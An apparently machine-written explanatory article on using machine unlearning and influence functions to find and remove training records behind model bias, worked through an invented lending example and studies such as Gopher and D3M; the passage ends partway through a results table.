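# Using machine unlearning to reduce bias in trained models

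## Biased models and what it means to unlearn something

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned from chosen data. Computer scientists developed it mainly to honour requests to delete personal records, and some have since applied it to discrimination. A model that decides on loans, sorts photographs or completes sentences can treat people differently by race, sex or age because of something in the records it learned from. Unlearning is meant to cancel the effect of those records without the expense of retraining the model. The two uses share much of their mathematics, but it is clear what the finished model should look like only in the case of deletion requests.

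An invented lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The application form does not ask for group, so the lender's model has no input for it, but the model does use the applicant's postcode, which is either North or South. In North live 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the rest of both groups live in South. The lender's staff approved 80% of past applicants from North and 40% of those from South, and the model approves applicants from each postcode at the same rates.

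| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in North | 400 | 100 |
| Applicants in South | 100 | 400 |
| Approvals in North (80%) | 320 | 80 |
| Approvals in South (40%) | 40 | 160 |
| All approvals | 360 (72%) | 240 (48%) |

The approval rate is 72% for group A and 48% for group B, a gap of 24 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67. Within each postcode the two groups have the same approval rate, so the whole gap comes from where people live.

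Race, sex and age are protected attributes, which means decisions should not depend on them. Postcode here is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. A legal paper, *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), describes a nearly identical hypothetical, in which a lender's in-house model gives heavy weight to zip code, "a strong proxy for race". Leaving the protected attribute out of a model is called "fairness through unawareness". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it ineffective because other features can usually predict the missing attribute.

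### Four ways to measure the bias

Write S for an applicant's group, Ŷ for the model's decision (1 means a loan) and Y for what the applicant would in fact do (1 means repay). Demographic parity holds when both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap, which is 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24 for the invented lender. Some researchers instead divide the lower rate by the higher one and set the threshold at 0.8, following an "80% rule" in the legal literature. The lender's ratio is 0.48 / 0.72 ≈ 0.67, which is below that threshold too.

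The measure is easy to compute and easy to criticise. A lender could satisfy it, Hardt and colleagues point out, by picking creditworthy applicants in one group and careless ones in the other, provided the percentages match. No malice is necessary: scarce data on the second group can produce the same result. And if the groups really do repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every repayment correctly. Their alternative is equal opportunity, which compares only people who would repay:

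P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)

Predictive parity turns the condition round. Among the people the model approves, the same share in each group should repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = B)

Neither can be calculated for the invented lender, whose records include decisions but not repayments. Real lenders have a milder form of this problem, since they see repayment only from the people they approved. Blattner and Nelson (2021) worked around it in *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of US mortgages, by checking whether rejected applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as a car loan.

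These criteria can also conflict with one another. The best-known demonstration concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, so that a "positive" is a high-risk label. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the error rates together in one identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV the share of high-risk labels that are correct, FPR the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label, and FNR the share of reoffenders without one. Predictive parity means equal PPV across groups. In the COMPAS data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR are equal across the two groups, the formula gives an FPR for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. As long as predictive parity holds and the base rates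 differ, no redesign of the score can equalize both FPR and FNR.

Equal opportunity constrains only the true positive rate, so, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows, it can hold together with predictive parity even when base rates differ. The groups' error rates then differ only in false positives, which for a lender are loans to people who will default.

Counterfactual bias asks something else: how much does the prediction for one person change when only the protected attribute changes? Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, define it for a person with group s and other features x as

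B(x, s) = | P(Ŷ = 1 | x, s) − P(Ŷ = 1 | x, s′) |

where s′ is the other group, and they average the result over a dataset. The invented loan model has no group input to flip. For every northern applicant the sum is 0.8 − 0.8, for every southern one 0.4 − 0.4, and the average is exactly zero. So a model with a 24-point gap between groups has a perfect score on this measure.

The problem comes from holding x fixed. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a causal version in which the features that depend on group membership change along with it. One of their examples is a car insurer who charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If members of one race also prefer red cars but don't drive any worse, they pay more, even though race isn't in the formula. We can apply the causal version to the loan model by assuming that group membership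 affects where people live and that nothing else links the two. Changing an applicant from A to B then also changes the chance of a northern address, and the average chance of approval drops from 72% to 48%, so the 24-point gap returns. Chen and colleagues cite the causal definition as the basis of their own, but their procedure changes only the attribute, so the two agree only if group membership causes none of the other features. The causal version also requires someone to supply the causal model, which Kusner and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

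### From deletion requests to machine unlearning

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loan model has two, the approval rates for North and South, while large language models have billions. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the recorded answer on one training example, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss over all the examples small. For the loan model, that search ends at 0.8 and 0.4, because those were the staff's approval rates. Deleting the past applications after training would not change either number.

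Machine unlearning was meant to fill this gap. The term goes back to 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, described systems that could drop a piece of data together with everything computed from it. Their first reason was privacy. Users were deleting Facebook accounts after a change of policy, and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under a European court ruling on the "right to be forgotten". The EU later wrote that right into its General Data Protection Regulation, where *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data. Cao and Yang also wanted systems to forget bad data, whether it was planted by an attacker or was just noise. In their example, a colleague lent a laptop to a friend who searched for a television quiz show, and news of the show kept arriving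 on the colleague's phone even after the search record was gone.

The forget set is the set of training examples whose effect we want to remove. We could delete them and retrain the model from scratch, but this is slow. Cao and Yang report that Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took over a day to retrain in order to forget a single polluted example. They rewrote the learning algorithm so that it computes the model from a few sums over the training data. To forget an example, they subtract its contribution from the sums and recompute the model, which took less than a second for Zozzle. The loan model already has this form. It is computed from the number of past applications and approvals in each postcode, so removing one person from those counts gives the same two rates as retraining from scratch.

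This is exact unlearning, in which the result matches retraining without the forget set. Since training usually involves chance (the starting values, the order of the examples), "matches" has to mean that unlearning and retraining produce each possible model with the same probability. Few large models can be reduced to a handful of sums, but SISA, a method described in the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), achieves exactness another way. It splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record. The combined model can be less accurate, and *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that sharding also puts fairness at risk.

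Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model directly and accepts a result that is merely near the retrained one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write this as a distance between the two distributions of models that must not exceed a tolerance. A common choice comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. For every set M of possible models it demands

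P(unlearned model in M) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in M) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Other distances would do, and the choice matters less than the baseline, which under every version of the definition is the model retrained without the forget set.

A model can unlearn a record and still predict it correctly. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) stress that a model retrained without an example often predicts it correctly, because it has learned the same pattern from similar ones. The model loses only the extra knowledge that came from that example. This may be nothing for an ordinary photograph of a cat, but it is a lot for one labelled "chair", since no other picture would lead a model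 to that answer.

### The missing reference model

Suppose a southern applicant from group B asks the lender to delete her record. The correct result is the model that training on every record but hers would have produced. Researchers can train that model for a test case and measure how closely a method that needs less computation matches it.

Suppose a regulator asks the lender to remove the bias against group B, and the engineers must decide which records to leave out when they retrain the model. If they delete every refusal from South, the retrained model will approve everyone there and the gap will reverse, with 84% of group A and 96% of group B receiving loans. If they delete only enough refusals to raise South's approval rate to 80%, the gap will close. Nothing in the files marks either set of refusals as "the bias". South's original 40% approval rate is an average over all its records,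 including both good and bad decisions, so removing any few of them hardly changes it.

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two goals by the reference model each aims to match. Removing the influence of given examples, which they call "untraining", aims at a model trained on everything except the forget set. Removing a behaviour aims at a model that never trained on any example of that behaviour. This requires the complete set of responsible examples, of which the forget set is normally just a sample. If the forget set is complete, the two goals coincide, but they concede that specifying the complete set may be impossible in practice. They also exclude abilities that have no natural set of corresponding training examples, such as detecting edges in images. A good deal of social bias probably resembles edge detection more than it resembles a batch of mislabelled photographs, and to that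 extent even their broader definition does not cover it.

An incomplete forget set causes problems even when it is clear which records count as bad. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) deliberately corrupted image datasets. In one test they added a small white patch to some pictures and relabelled them, so that the model would misclassify anything with the patch. In another they swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave unlearning methods only part of the corrupted set. When 1% of the training data was corrupted, retraining without 80% of the corrupted images did not undo the harm, because the model still learned the same error from the remaining 20%. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the effect of the patch with only 10% of the corrupted images identified, but it significantly reduced the model's overall accuracy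 and failed completely on the swapped labels. Retraining, the gold standard for privacy, is therefore not a gold standard when some of the bad data goes undetected, a point that *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats.

These researchers had corrupted the data themselves, so they knew the true labels and what a clean model would do. The lender doesn't know this, and several models are possible. One that approves 60% of applicants in both postcodes would have no gap and grant 600 loans, as many as before. One that approves 80% in both would also have no gap, but would grant 800. If southern applicants really do repay less often, one could even defend the present model. Choosing among these models is a decision about lending policy that retraining cannot settle.

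Yoon and colleagues conclude that goals of this kind, where someone must first decide what the model should and should not do, should not be called "machine unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues would instead use "unlearning" for behaviours and "untraining" for records. Both groups agree on the more important point that success at one task is no evidence of success at the other. For example, a method can reproduce the retrained model almost perfectly and still leave the bias in place.

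### Why the source of the bias matters

The lender's goal should depend on why South had the lower approval rate. The groups may really differ in how often they repay, and *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) warns that a low approval ratio may reflect only that difference. Its audit of a US online lender shows how misleading such ratios can be. That lender's model used neither race nor gender. Across 79,251 loans from 2019, those to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. Lower profit at a given risk means cheaper credit, so the pricing errors had favoured Black borrowers and men. The researchers traced the errors to a model that underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, and found that adding race and gender as inputs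 would correct them. The evidence is limited because they inferred race and gender from names and, since the lender withheld its own risk score, tested a stand-in trained on the same features. Still, the remedy in this case is to give the model more information, so unlearning would not help.

How much of a recorded difference to accept as real depends partly on outlook. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts people who take the data at face value with people who presume the groups are equal and attribute any difference to injustice. The two sides can disagree about whether the same table of approvals is accurate or biased.

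Unjust past decisions are another source of bias. If the lender's staff turned away southerners who would have repaid, the model has learned the staff's habits, and training it on more records of the same kind will only reinforce them. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes an engineer whose hiring model, trained on human ratings of candidates, scores women too low. He adds many more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve, because the ratings are biased.

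His colleague has more success. Her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces because its training sample is skewed, and it improves when she adds photographs of women. ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million pictures, had the same flaw on a larger scale. About 45% of its images came from the United States and 1% from China, and models trained on it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India. Deleting records can't supply the missing ones, though removing some of the majority's examples can at least restore the balance.

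Measurement can be faulty because there is too little information about some people. Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used US credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, mostly because their credit files held less information. Fitting a separate model to each group barely helped. In simulations, making the scores equally precise across groups cut the disparity in approvals by about half, but that requires better credit files, which removing records cannot supply.

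Sometimes a model's bias can be traced to particular training records. The Adult dataset, a standard test for fairness methods, asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, report that the dataset lists household income instead of individual income for some married men, which makes being a married man look like a sign of high pay. They found the responsible records with influence functions, formulas that estimate how a model would change without a given training example. Those records come close to being a forget set, the set of examples whose influence unlearning is meant to remove.

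## Finding the training examples behind a biased decision

Suppose the lender has records showing that its staff approved 200 of 500 past applicants from South and 400 of 500 from North. The model's 24-point gap comes from these 1,000 records, but we need a rule for deciding how much any of them contributed. The usual rule is counterfactual, meaning that a set of examples is responsible for a bias to the extent that a model trained without those examples is less biased.

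Pradhan and colleagues turned this rule into a number, causal responsibility, for a system they named Gopher. Write F(θ) for the bias of a model with parameters θ, measured on test data, and θ₋S for the parameters that training produces without the set S. The responsibility of S is

R(S) = [F(θ) − F(θ₋S)] / F(θ)

If the lender retrains without 100 of the southern refusals, South's approval rate rises to 200/400, or 50%. The gap falls from 24 points to 18, so those 100 records have a responsibility of 6/24, or 25%. A negative value would mean the bias had grown. Removing all 300 refusals reverses the gap to −12 points, and the formula gives 150%, which is hard to interpret. Pradhan and colleagues therefore call a set a "root cause" only if removing it shrinks the bias without taking it below zero.

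Any other 100 southern refusals would also score 25%. The model uses only the postcode, so refusing someone who would have repaid lowers the South's approval rate as much as refusing someone who would not. Northern approvals also contribute to the gap. Removing 100 of them lowers the North's rate to 75% and the gap to 21 points, a score of 12.5%. A record is responsible if removing it changes the gap, whether or not the staff made a mistake.

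### Two records that do the same work

The counterfactual rule can miss a record's responsibility for a decision when the training data contains a duplicate of that record. Suppose the lender instead uses a model that copies the decision on the most similar past applicant, and a self-employed baker from South applies. The staff refused two past applicants who match her exactly but approved the next most similar one. If the lender deletes one of the matching records, the model still refuses the baker because the other remains. If the lender deletes both, the model approves her. Under the rule, the pair is therefore fully responsible for the refusal, but neither record is responsible on its own.

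Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their standard example is a house that two arsonists set alight at the same moment. The formula still works here because it applies to sets, so it gives the right answer for the pair of records. But scoring records one at a time and keeping the high scorers won't find that pair. Similarly, in Goel and colleagues' experiments with corrupted images, the 20% of them that remained were enough to teach the model the same error.

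Data Shapley, an alternative measure, averages a record's effect over many subsets of the data. It would give each of the two matching records half the responsibility. But Pradhan and colleagues point out that it requires a lot of retraining.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Even the plain counterfactual rule requires retraining the model once for every set of records, and 1,000 records have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to study how single observations affect an estimate, replace the retraining with a calculation.

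Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss L(θ) over n examples. At the minimum the slope is zero, so ∇L(θ*) = 0. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The best parameters shift to θ_ε, where the new slope is zero:

∇L(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) = 0

Here ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z alone. If ε is tiny, θ_ε lies very close to θ*, and a straight line describes the slope well enough between them. The slope of L starts from zero at θ* and grows in proportion to H, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), which measures how sharply the loss curves. So

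H (θ_ε − θ*) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ*) ≈ 0, which gives θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. To get from the parameters to the bias, multiply by how the bias changes with the parameters:

change in F ≈ (1/n) ∇F(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The expensive part, H, is the same for every record, so the work of preparing it happens only once.

South's approval rate can be checked by hand. Let θ be the rate, let y be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let the loss on a record be ½(θ − y)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, 0.4. For a refusal, the slope of the loss is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, the second derivative is 1 and n is 500, so removing one refusal should raise the rate by 0.4/500 = 0.0008. Retraining without it gives 200/499 ≈ 0.4008, which agrees. South is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A, so the gap between the groups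 narrows by 0.6 times the rise, or 0.00048. Removing a northern approval narrows it by 0.00024, half as much, which matches the ratio of the 25% and 12.5% above.

The derivation needs a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Training must also have reached that point, or the slope at θ* isn't zero. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, meets these conditions if it includes the usual penalty on large parameters. Deep networks don't, because their loss has many valleys and flat stretches, where H⁻¹ may not exist or may give the wrong direction. Engineers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and retraining without the record can end in a different valley for reasons unrelated to its removal.

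The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the formula computable but changes what it predicts. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that damped estimates for neural networks match the results of another procedure, the "proximal Bregman response function", more closely than those of retraining. This procedure starts from the trained network and changes the weight of the chosen records, while penalising changes in the network's other outputs and in its parameters. A network held close to its present behaviour may keep a bias that a network trained from scratch would never acquire, so the estimate could miss records that caused the bias.

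The bias measure also has to be smooth. A count of yes-or-no decisions stays flat and then jumps as the parameters change, so the calculation has to use the model's predicted probabilities.

### Why the estimates fail for groups

A single record rarely explains a bias, so the interesting case is a group. The simplest estimate adds up the influences of its members. For southern refusals this gives:

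| Refusals removed | South's rate, estimated | South's rate, retrained | Responsibility for the gap, estimated | Responsibility for the gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4008 | 0.4008 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 20% | 25% |
| 250 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 50% | 100% |

Removing 250 refusals closes the gap completely, but their summed influences account for only half of it, because each influence is calculated as if that refusal were the first one removed. Each removal leaves fewer records and a higher rate, so the next one has more effect. The 250th removal raises the rate by 0.0032, four times as much as the first.

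The sum still ranks the groups correctly. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern across a range of real datasets in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*: a group's predicted effect correlated surprisingly well with its actual effect, even where the errors in size were large. Their theoretical analysis shows that this need not hold in general. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing which records to investigate. Claiming that certain records account for half the bias also requires an accurate estimate of the size of their effect, and confirming that estimate requires retraining the model without them.

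Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the sum in two ways. Removing a share p of the records increases the weight of each remaining record, so they divide the sum by 1 − p. They also add a term for any difference between the group's curvature and that of the data as a whole. In the South example, all records have the same curvature, so this term is zero. Dividing by 1 − p gives changes of 0.08/0.8 = 0.10 for 100 refusals and 0.20/0.5 = 0.40 for 250, which lead to the exact rates, 0.50 and 0.80.

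The correction works less well on real models, but it still helped with logistic regression. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with half the training examples removed, it improved the correlation between estimated and true effects by over 55%. It made little difference for small random groups and more for small groups of similar examples, whose effects pull the model in one direction. With a neural network of two hidden layers, it hardly helped. Both the plain sum and the corrected version underestimated the true effects, and neither correlated significantly with them.

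Two papers from 2026 return to the problem. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, leave the estimated shift in the parameters alone and look at how the measured quantity responds to it. If δ is the summed shift and H_F the curvature of the measured quantity, they add

½ δᵀ H_F δ

to the usual sum. This term splits into one contribution for every pair of examples. Where H_F is positive, as for a loss near its minimum, the contribution is positive for two examples that push the model in similar directions and negative for two that push it in opposite ones. So the estimate can now distinguish a group of near-duplicates from a group of unrelated examples with the same individual scores.

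They compared the estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of examples chosen to be similar. The plain sum did well on handwritten digits, but on the harder combinations its rank correlation with the retraining results was close to zero. The new term raised the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67, while Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results.

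The new term does not improve the lender's estimate. The gap is 0.48 minus 0.6 times South's rate, which is linear, so its curvature is zero and the estimate for 100 refusals stays at 0.48. The error is in the estimate of how far the rate moves, a part of the method that Heo and colleagues did not change. The term might help with a demographic parity gap computed from a logistic regression, which does curve, but they did not measure bias in any of their six tests.

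Choi and colleagues start from another weakness of the sum, that opposite effects cancel. Removing 60 southern refusals and 40 southern approvals leaves the approval rate at exactly 40%. The group as a whole has no influence, though 60 of its records widen the gap and 40 narrow it. Their method splits a group into clusters of records with similar effects and adjusts the weight of each cluster's contribution, taking into account the curvature of the removed examples. In the one-parameter South example, a single cluster is enough, and the method gives the correct 0.50 and 0.80.

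In the experiments, R² measured how closely the predicted changes in test loss matched the reference values, with 1 being a perfect match. For a logistic regression that tells dogs from fish, with 30% of the training images removed, R² rose from 0.891 to 0.945. For a larger image network with 1% removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. These figures are high for a neural network, but the reference values came from the proximal response described above, not from retraining, so they don't show how well the method would predict the changes in test loss after retraining from scratch.

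### What Gopher found

Gopher predates the 2026 work and uses the corrected formula of Basu and colleagues. A list of several hundred responsible records would be hard to learn from, so Pradhan and colleagues search for groups with short descriptions, such as "women under 45". The search starts with single conditions and combines them step by step. It drops any group below a minimum share of the data (5% in the main experiments) and keeps a combination only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of both groups it came from. It then ranks the remaining groups by responsibility divided by share of the data, and skips any that overlap too much with one already on the list.

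Because the search starts broad, duplicates like the two refusals that matched the baker normally end up in the same group. The search could still miss two groups that have the same effect but nothing in common, since the descriptions join conditions only with "and".

Pradhan and colleagues first compared the estimates with retraining on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers. The corrected formula came closer to the true change in bias than the plain sum did, especially for large groups, and it was most accurate when the removal left the parameters nearly unchanged. It was also up to 10,000 times faster than retraining for removals of up to 10% of the data. However, for a neural network on the Adult income data, the one-time preparation took about 1,800 seconds and the search another 56, while retraining without one group took a little over 10. Gopher therefore saves time only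 when there are more than about 180 groups to compare. The search on German Credit considered many more than that, including 13,625 combinations of four conditions.

The figures below for how much of a bias each group explains come from retraining, so they don't depend on how accurate the estimates are. The estimates were used only to choose which groups to list.

On the German Credit dataset, a logistic regression was biased by age, rating older customers as better risks. The top group on Gopher's list was women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the records and accounted for 55.2% of the bias. The second group, men of the same age who had repaid all their credit as agreed, made up 6.25% of the records and accounted for 35.8% of the bias. A third group accounted for 14.8%, which brings the total above 100%, so the figures cannot be shares of a whole.

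Pradhan and colleagues suggest that these records may contain errors, because most of the older people in them are labelled "low risk". But according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, that label records whether a borrower paid every instalment on time. If so, the "responsible" customers may simply be older people who paid their debts.

The same survey also casts doubt on the description of the top group. The widely used version of German Credit stores sex and marital status in one variable. Contrary to the documentation, one of its codes covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover a customer's sex from it. Gopher's "women aged 45 or over" therefore very likely include single men. The 55.2% still stands, since it came from deleting those particular records, whatever their label, but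 any explanation of why older women matter so much would rest on a coding mistake.

For the Adult data, the bias is between men and women. Pradhan and colleagues used a small neural network, with one layer of ten nodes, but the corrected formula still greatly underestimated the true effects. The three groups on the list each covered 6% to 8% of the records and explained 12%, 11% and 6% of the bias.

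Married people, about 47% of the records, were not on the list, although removing them eliminated almost all the bias. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the omission to a low score for responsibility per record. But by their figures from retraining, married people score about 2 (nearly all the bias divided by 47% of the data), while the top two groups on the list score 1.5 and 1.8. Gopher ranks groups by estimated responsibility, so the formula's underestimates probably kept the most important group in the dataset off the list.

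Pradhan and colleagues attribute the strong influence of marriage to Adult listing household incomes in place of individual ones, and to the data containing more married men than married women. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018) had already reported the income problem, and Gopher showed its effect on a model. In the 2018 analysis, 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, and the difference shrank to about two points after adjustment for marital status, education and other factors. The paper traced the income figure to the adjusted gross income on people's tax forms, which for couples who file jointly "could be household income", and advised against using Adult to study gender discrimination.

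The survey behind Adult does contain a figure of this kind. *UH_AGI_A1*, a documentation page from the US census data distributor IPUMS, describes an adjusted gross income variable that assigns each person the value for the head of their tax-filing unit. It is less clear that Adult's label was built from that variable. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the dataset by matching its variables, row by row, to the original census records. They found exact matches for all variables except native country and a survey weight, and they treat the label as one individual's income. If they are right, there may be no measurement fault, and the responsible records accurately show who earned what in the early 1990s.

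Ding and colleagues also found that the gap between groups changed substantially when they moved the $50,000 income threshold. In 1994, about 24% of people had incomes above $50,000, but only 11% of women did. The shares of the bias that Gopher assigns to particular records therefore hold only for this threshold.

The third dataset covers 72,548 people whom New York police stopped and questioned. The model predicts whether the police also frisked them, and its bias is by race. Gopher's top three groups made up 17%, 13% and 7% of the records and explained 25.6%, 13.7% and 8.2% of the bias. They consisted of Black people whom the police had frisked and white people whom they had not. One group included white people who were not frisked even though they had seemed to be looking for someone to rob. These labels record police officers' decisions, so unlike the loan repayments in the German data,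 they can themselves be discriminatory. The formula treats both kinds of label the same way, so identifying unjust decisions requires knowing how the data came about.

On these police records, a much simpler method found one group that was as useful as Gopher's best. A decision tree fitted to the plain, uncorrected influences found a group with 13.2% of the records that explained 27% of the bias. Gopher's best group contained more records and explained slightly less. The tree's other two groups were less useful, and one of them explained only 0.15% of the bias.

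Gopher can also look for changes to a group's records that would reduce the bias, which helps to show which feature is causing it. In a logistic regression on Adult, deleting the divorced, separated and widowed people aged 45 or over cut the bias by 13.3%. Changing their records to married cut it by 13.8%, so their marital status seems to account for the whole effect. On German Credit, changing the top group's records to those of men under 45 cut the bias by 42%, somewhat less than deleting the group did.

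In all these cases, nobody knew beforehand which records were at fault. Pradhan and colleagues ran one test in which they did know, because they had planted the bad records using a published attack designed to make models less fair. A standard outlier detector found none of them, since they looked just like the rest of the data. When the researchers instead sorted the data into clusters and ranked the clusters by estimated influence on the bias, the top two contained almost 70% of the planted records. The result is promising, but this was an easy case because the attack is meant to make its records influential.

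## Deleting those examples and training again

The simplest way to act on a list of suspect records is to delete them and train the model again. Other unlearning methods aim to approximate the result of this retraining, so any bias that remains after retraining would also remain after a perfect approximation.

### Deleting a wrong decision or correcting it

Suppose 100 of the lender's 300 southern refusals were unjust, meaning those applicants would have repaid, and every other decision was right. The lender could delete the 100 records or relabel them as approvals.

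| | Southern records | Approvals | South's rate | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 500 | 200 | 40% | 24 points |
| Delete the 100 unjust refusals | 400 | 200 | 50% | 18 points |
| Relabel them as approvals | 500 | 300 | 60% | 12 points |

Deletion raises the South's estimated approval rate by half as much as relabelling does. Without the 100 records, the model estimates the rate from the other 400, half of which are approvals, and gets 50%. The lender would get the same rate by keeping all 100 applicants and approving 50 of them, but all 100 were creditworthy. Each record combined a mistaken refusal with a real application from a southerner who would have repaid, and deletion discards both. With n southern records, a approvals and u unjust refusals, deletion gives a rate of a/(n − u). Relabelling gives (a + u)/n, which is higher as long as some refusals remain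 after the unjust ones are corrected. To reach 60% by deletion alone, the lender would have to remove 167 refusals, at least 67 of them justified.

Relabelling requires more knowledge than deletion, however, because the lender must find out whether people it turned away would have repaid, perhaps from their record on other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgages. Deletion makes more sense when the lender knows only that a decision is worthless. If a loan officer had decided cases by tossing a coin, nobody could say which refusals were wrong, but there would be no reason to train on any of them.

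The corrected model still has a 12-point gap, because in this version of the example fewer southerners would repay. The lender may decide to close that gap as well, but the staff's mistakes did not cause it.

An incomplete list makes deletion weaker still. If an audit finds only 50 of the 100 unjust refusals, deleting them raises the South's rate to 44.4% and leaves a gap of 21.3 points. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Forgetting Similar Samples*, 2026) studied this problem with image datasets that contained slightly altered copies of certain pictures. They retrained a model from scratch without one of the originals and tried to reconstruct the model's training images. Some of the deleted picture's influence persisted through the copies. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure of unlearning, although the retrained model meets the usual definition of successful unlearning.

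### D3M and the worst-served group

D3M is a method for finding training examples that lower a model's accuracy on the groups it handles worst. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) tests it on CelebA-Age, a set of celebrity photographs that a model must sort into "young" and "old". In the 50,000 training photographs, old men and young women outnumbered young men and old women by four to one, so a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting age. After standard training, the model's accuracy on the worst of these four groups, called worst-group accuracy, was 56.7%.

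The method has five steps:

1. Train the model and measure its average loss ℓ_g on each group g, using a small validation set with group labels. The much larger training set doesn't need them.
2. For each training photograph i and validation photograph z, estimate τ(z)ᵢ, the amount by which training on i raises the log-odds that the model gives to the right answer for z. A tool called TRAK calculates this from gradients, much as influence functions do, and averages the results over many models.
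3. Average τ(z)ᵢ over the validation photographs in each group to get τ(g)ᵢ.
4. Combine the group averages into one score for each training photograph, with more weight on groups that have a higher loss: Aᵢ = Σ_g e^(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g e^(ℓ_g)
5. Delete every training photograph with a negative score and train again.

For example, if two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, their weights are 0.69 and 0.31. If a photograph lowers the log-odds by 0.02 for the first group and raises them by 0.03 for the second, its score is 0.69 × (−0.02) + 0.31 × 0.03 = −0.0045. D3M deletes it, even though it helps the second group more than it hurts the first.

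The scores are based on the assumption that the effects of different examples add up, which is unreliable for large groups, as we saw with the southern refusals. But D3M uses the scores only to choose which examples to delete, and the accuracies below were measured after retraining without those examples.

On CelebA-Age, D3M raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Balancing, the standard alternative, reached 68.5%. It deletes photographs at random from the larger groups until all four groups are the same size, which meant removing 30,000 photographs. Jain and colleagues say in their introduction that D3M removed 2.4 times fewer, but in their experiments they mention 10,000 removals, which would be three times fewer.

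They ran the same comparison on three other tasks. In CelebA-Blond, the model identifies hair colour in photographs where 94% of the blond people are women. In Waterbirds, it identifies the type of bird, which the background usually indicates. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "not" are a misleading clue. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

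| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Balancing by deletion | Both sets | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Balancing by resampling | Both sets | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| GroupDRO | Both sets | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

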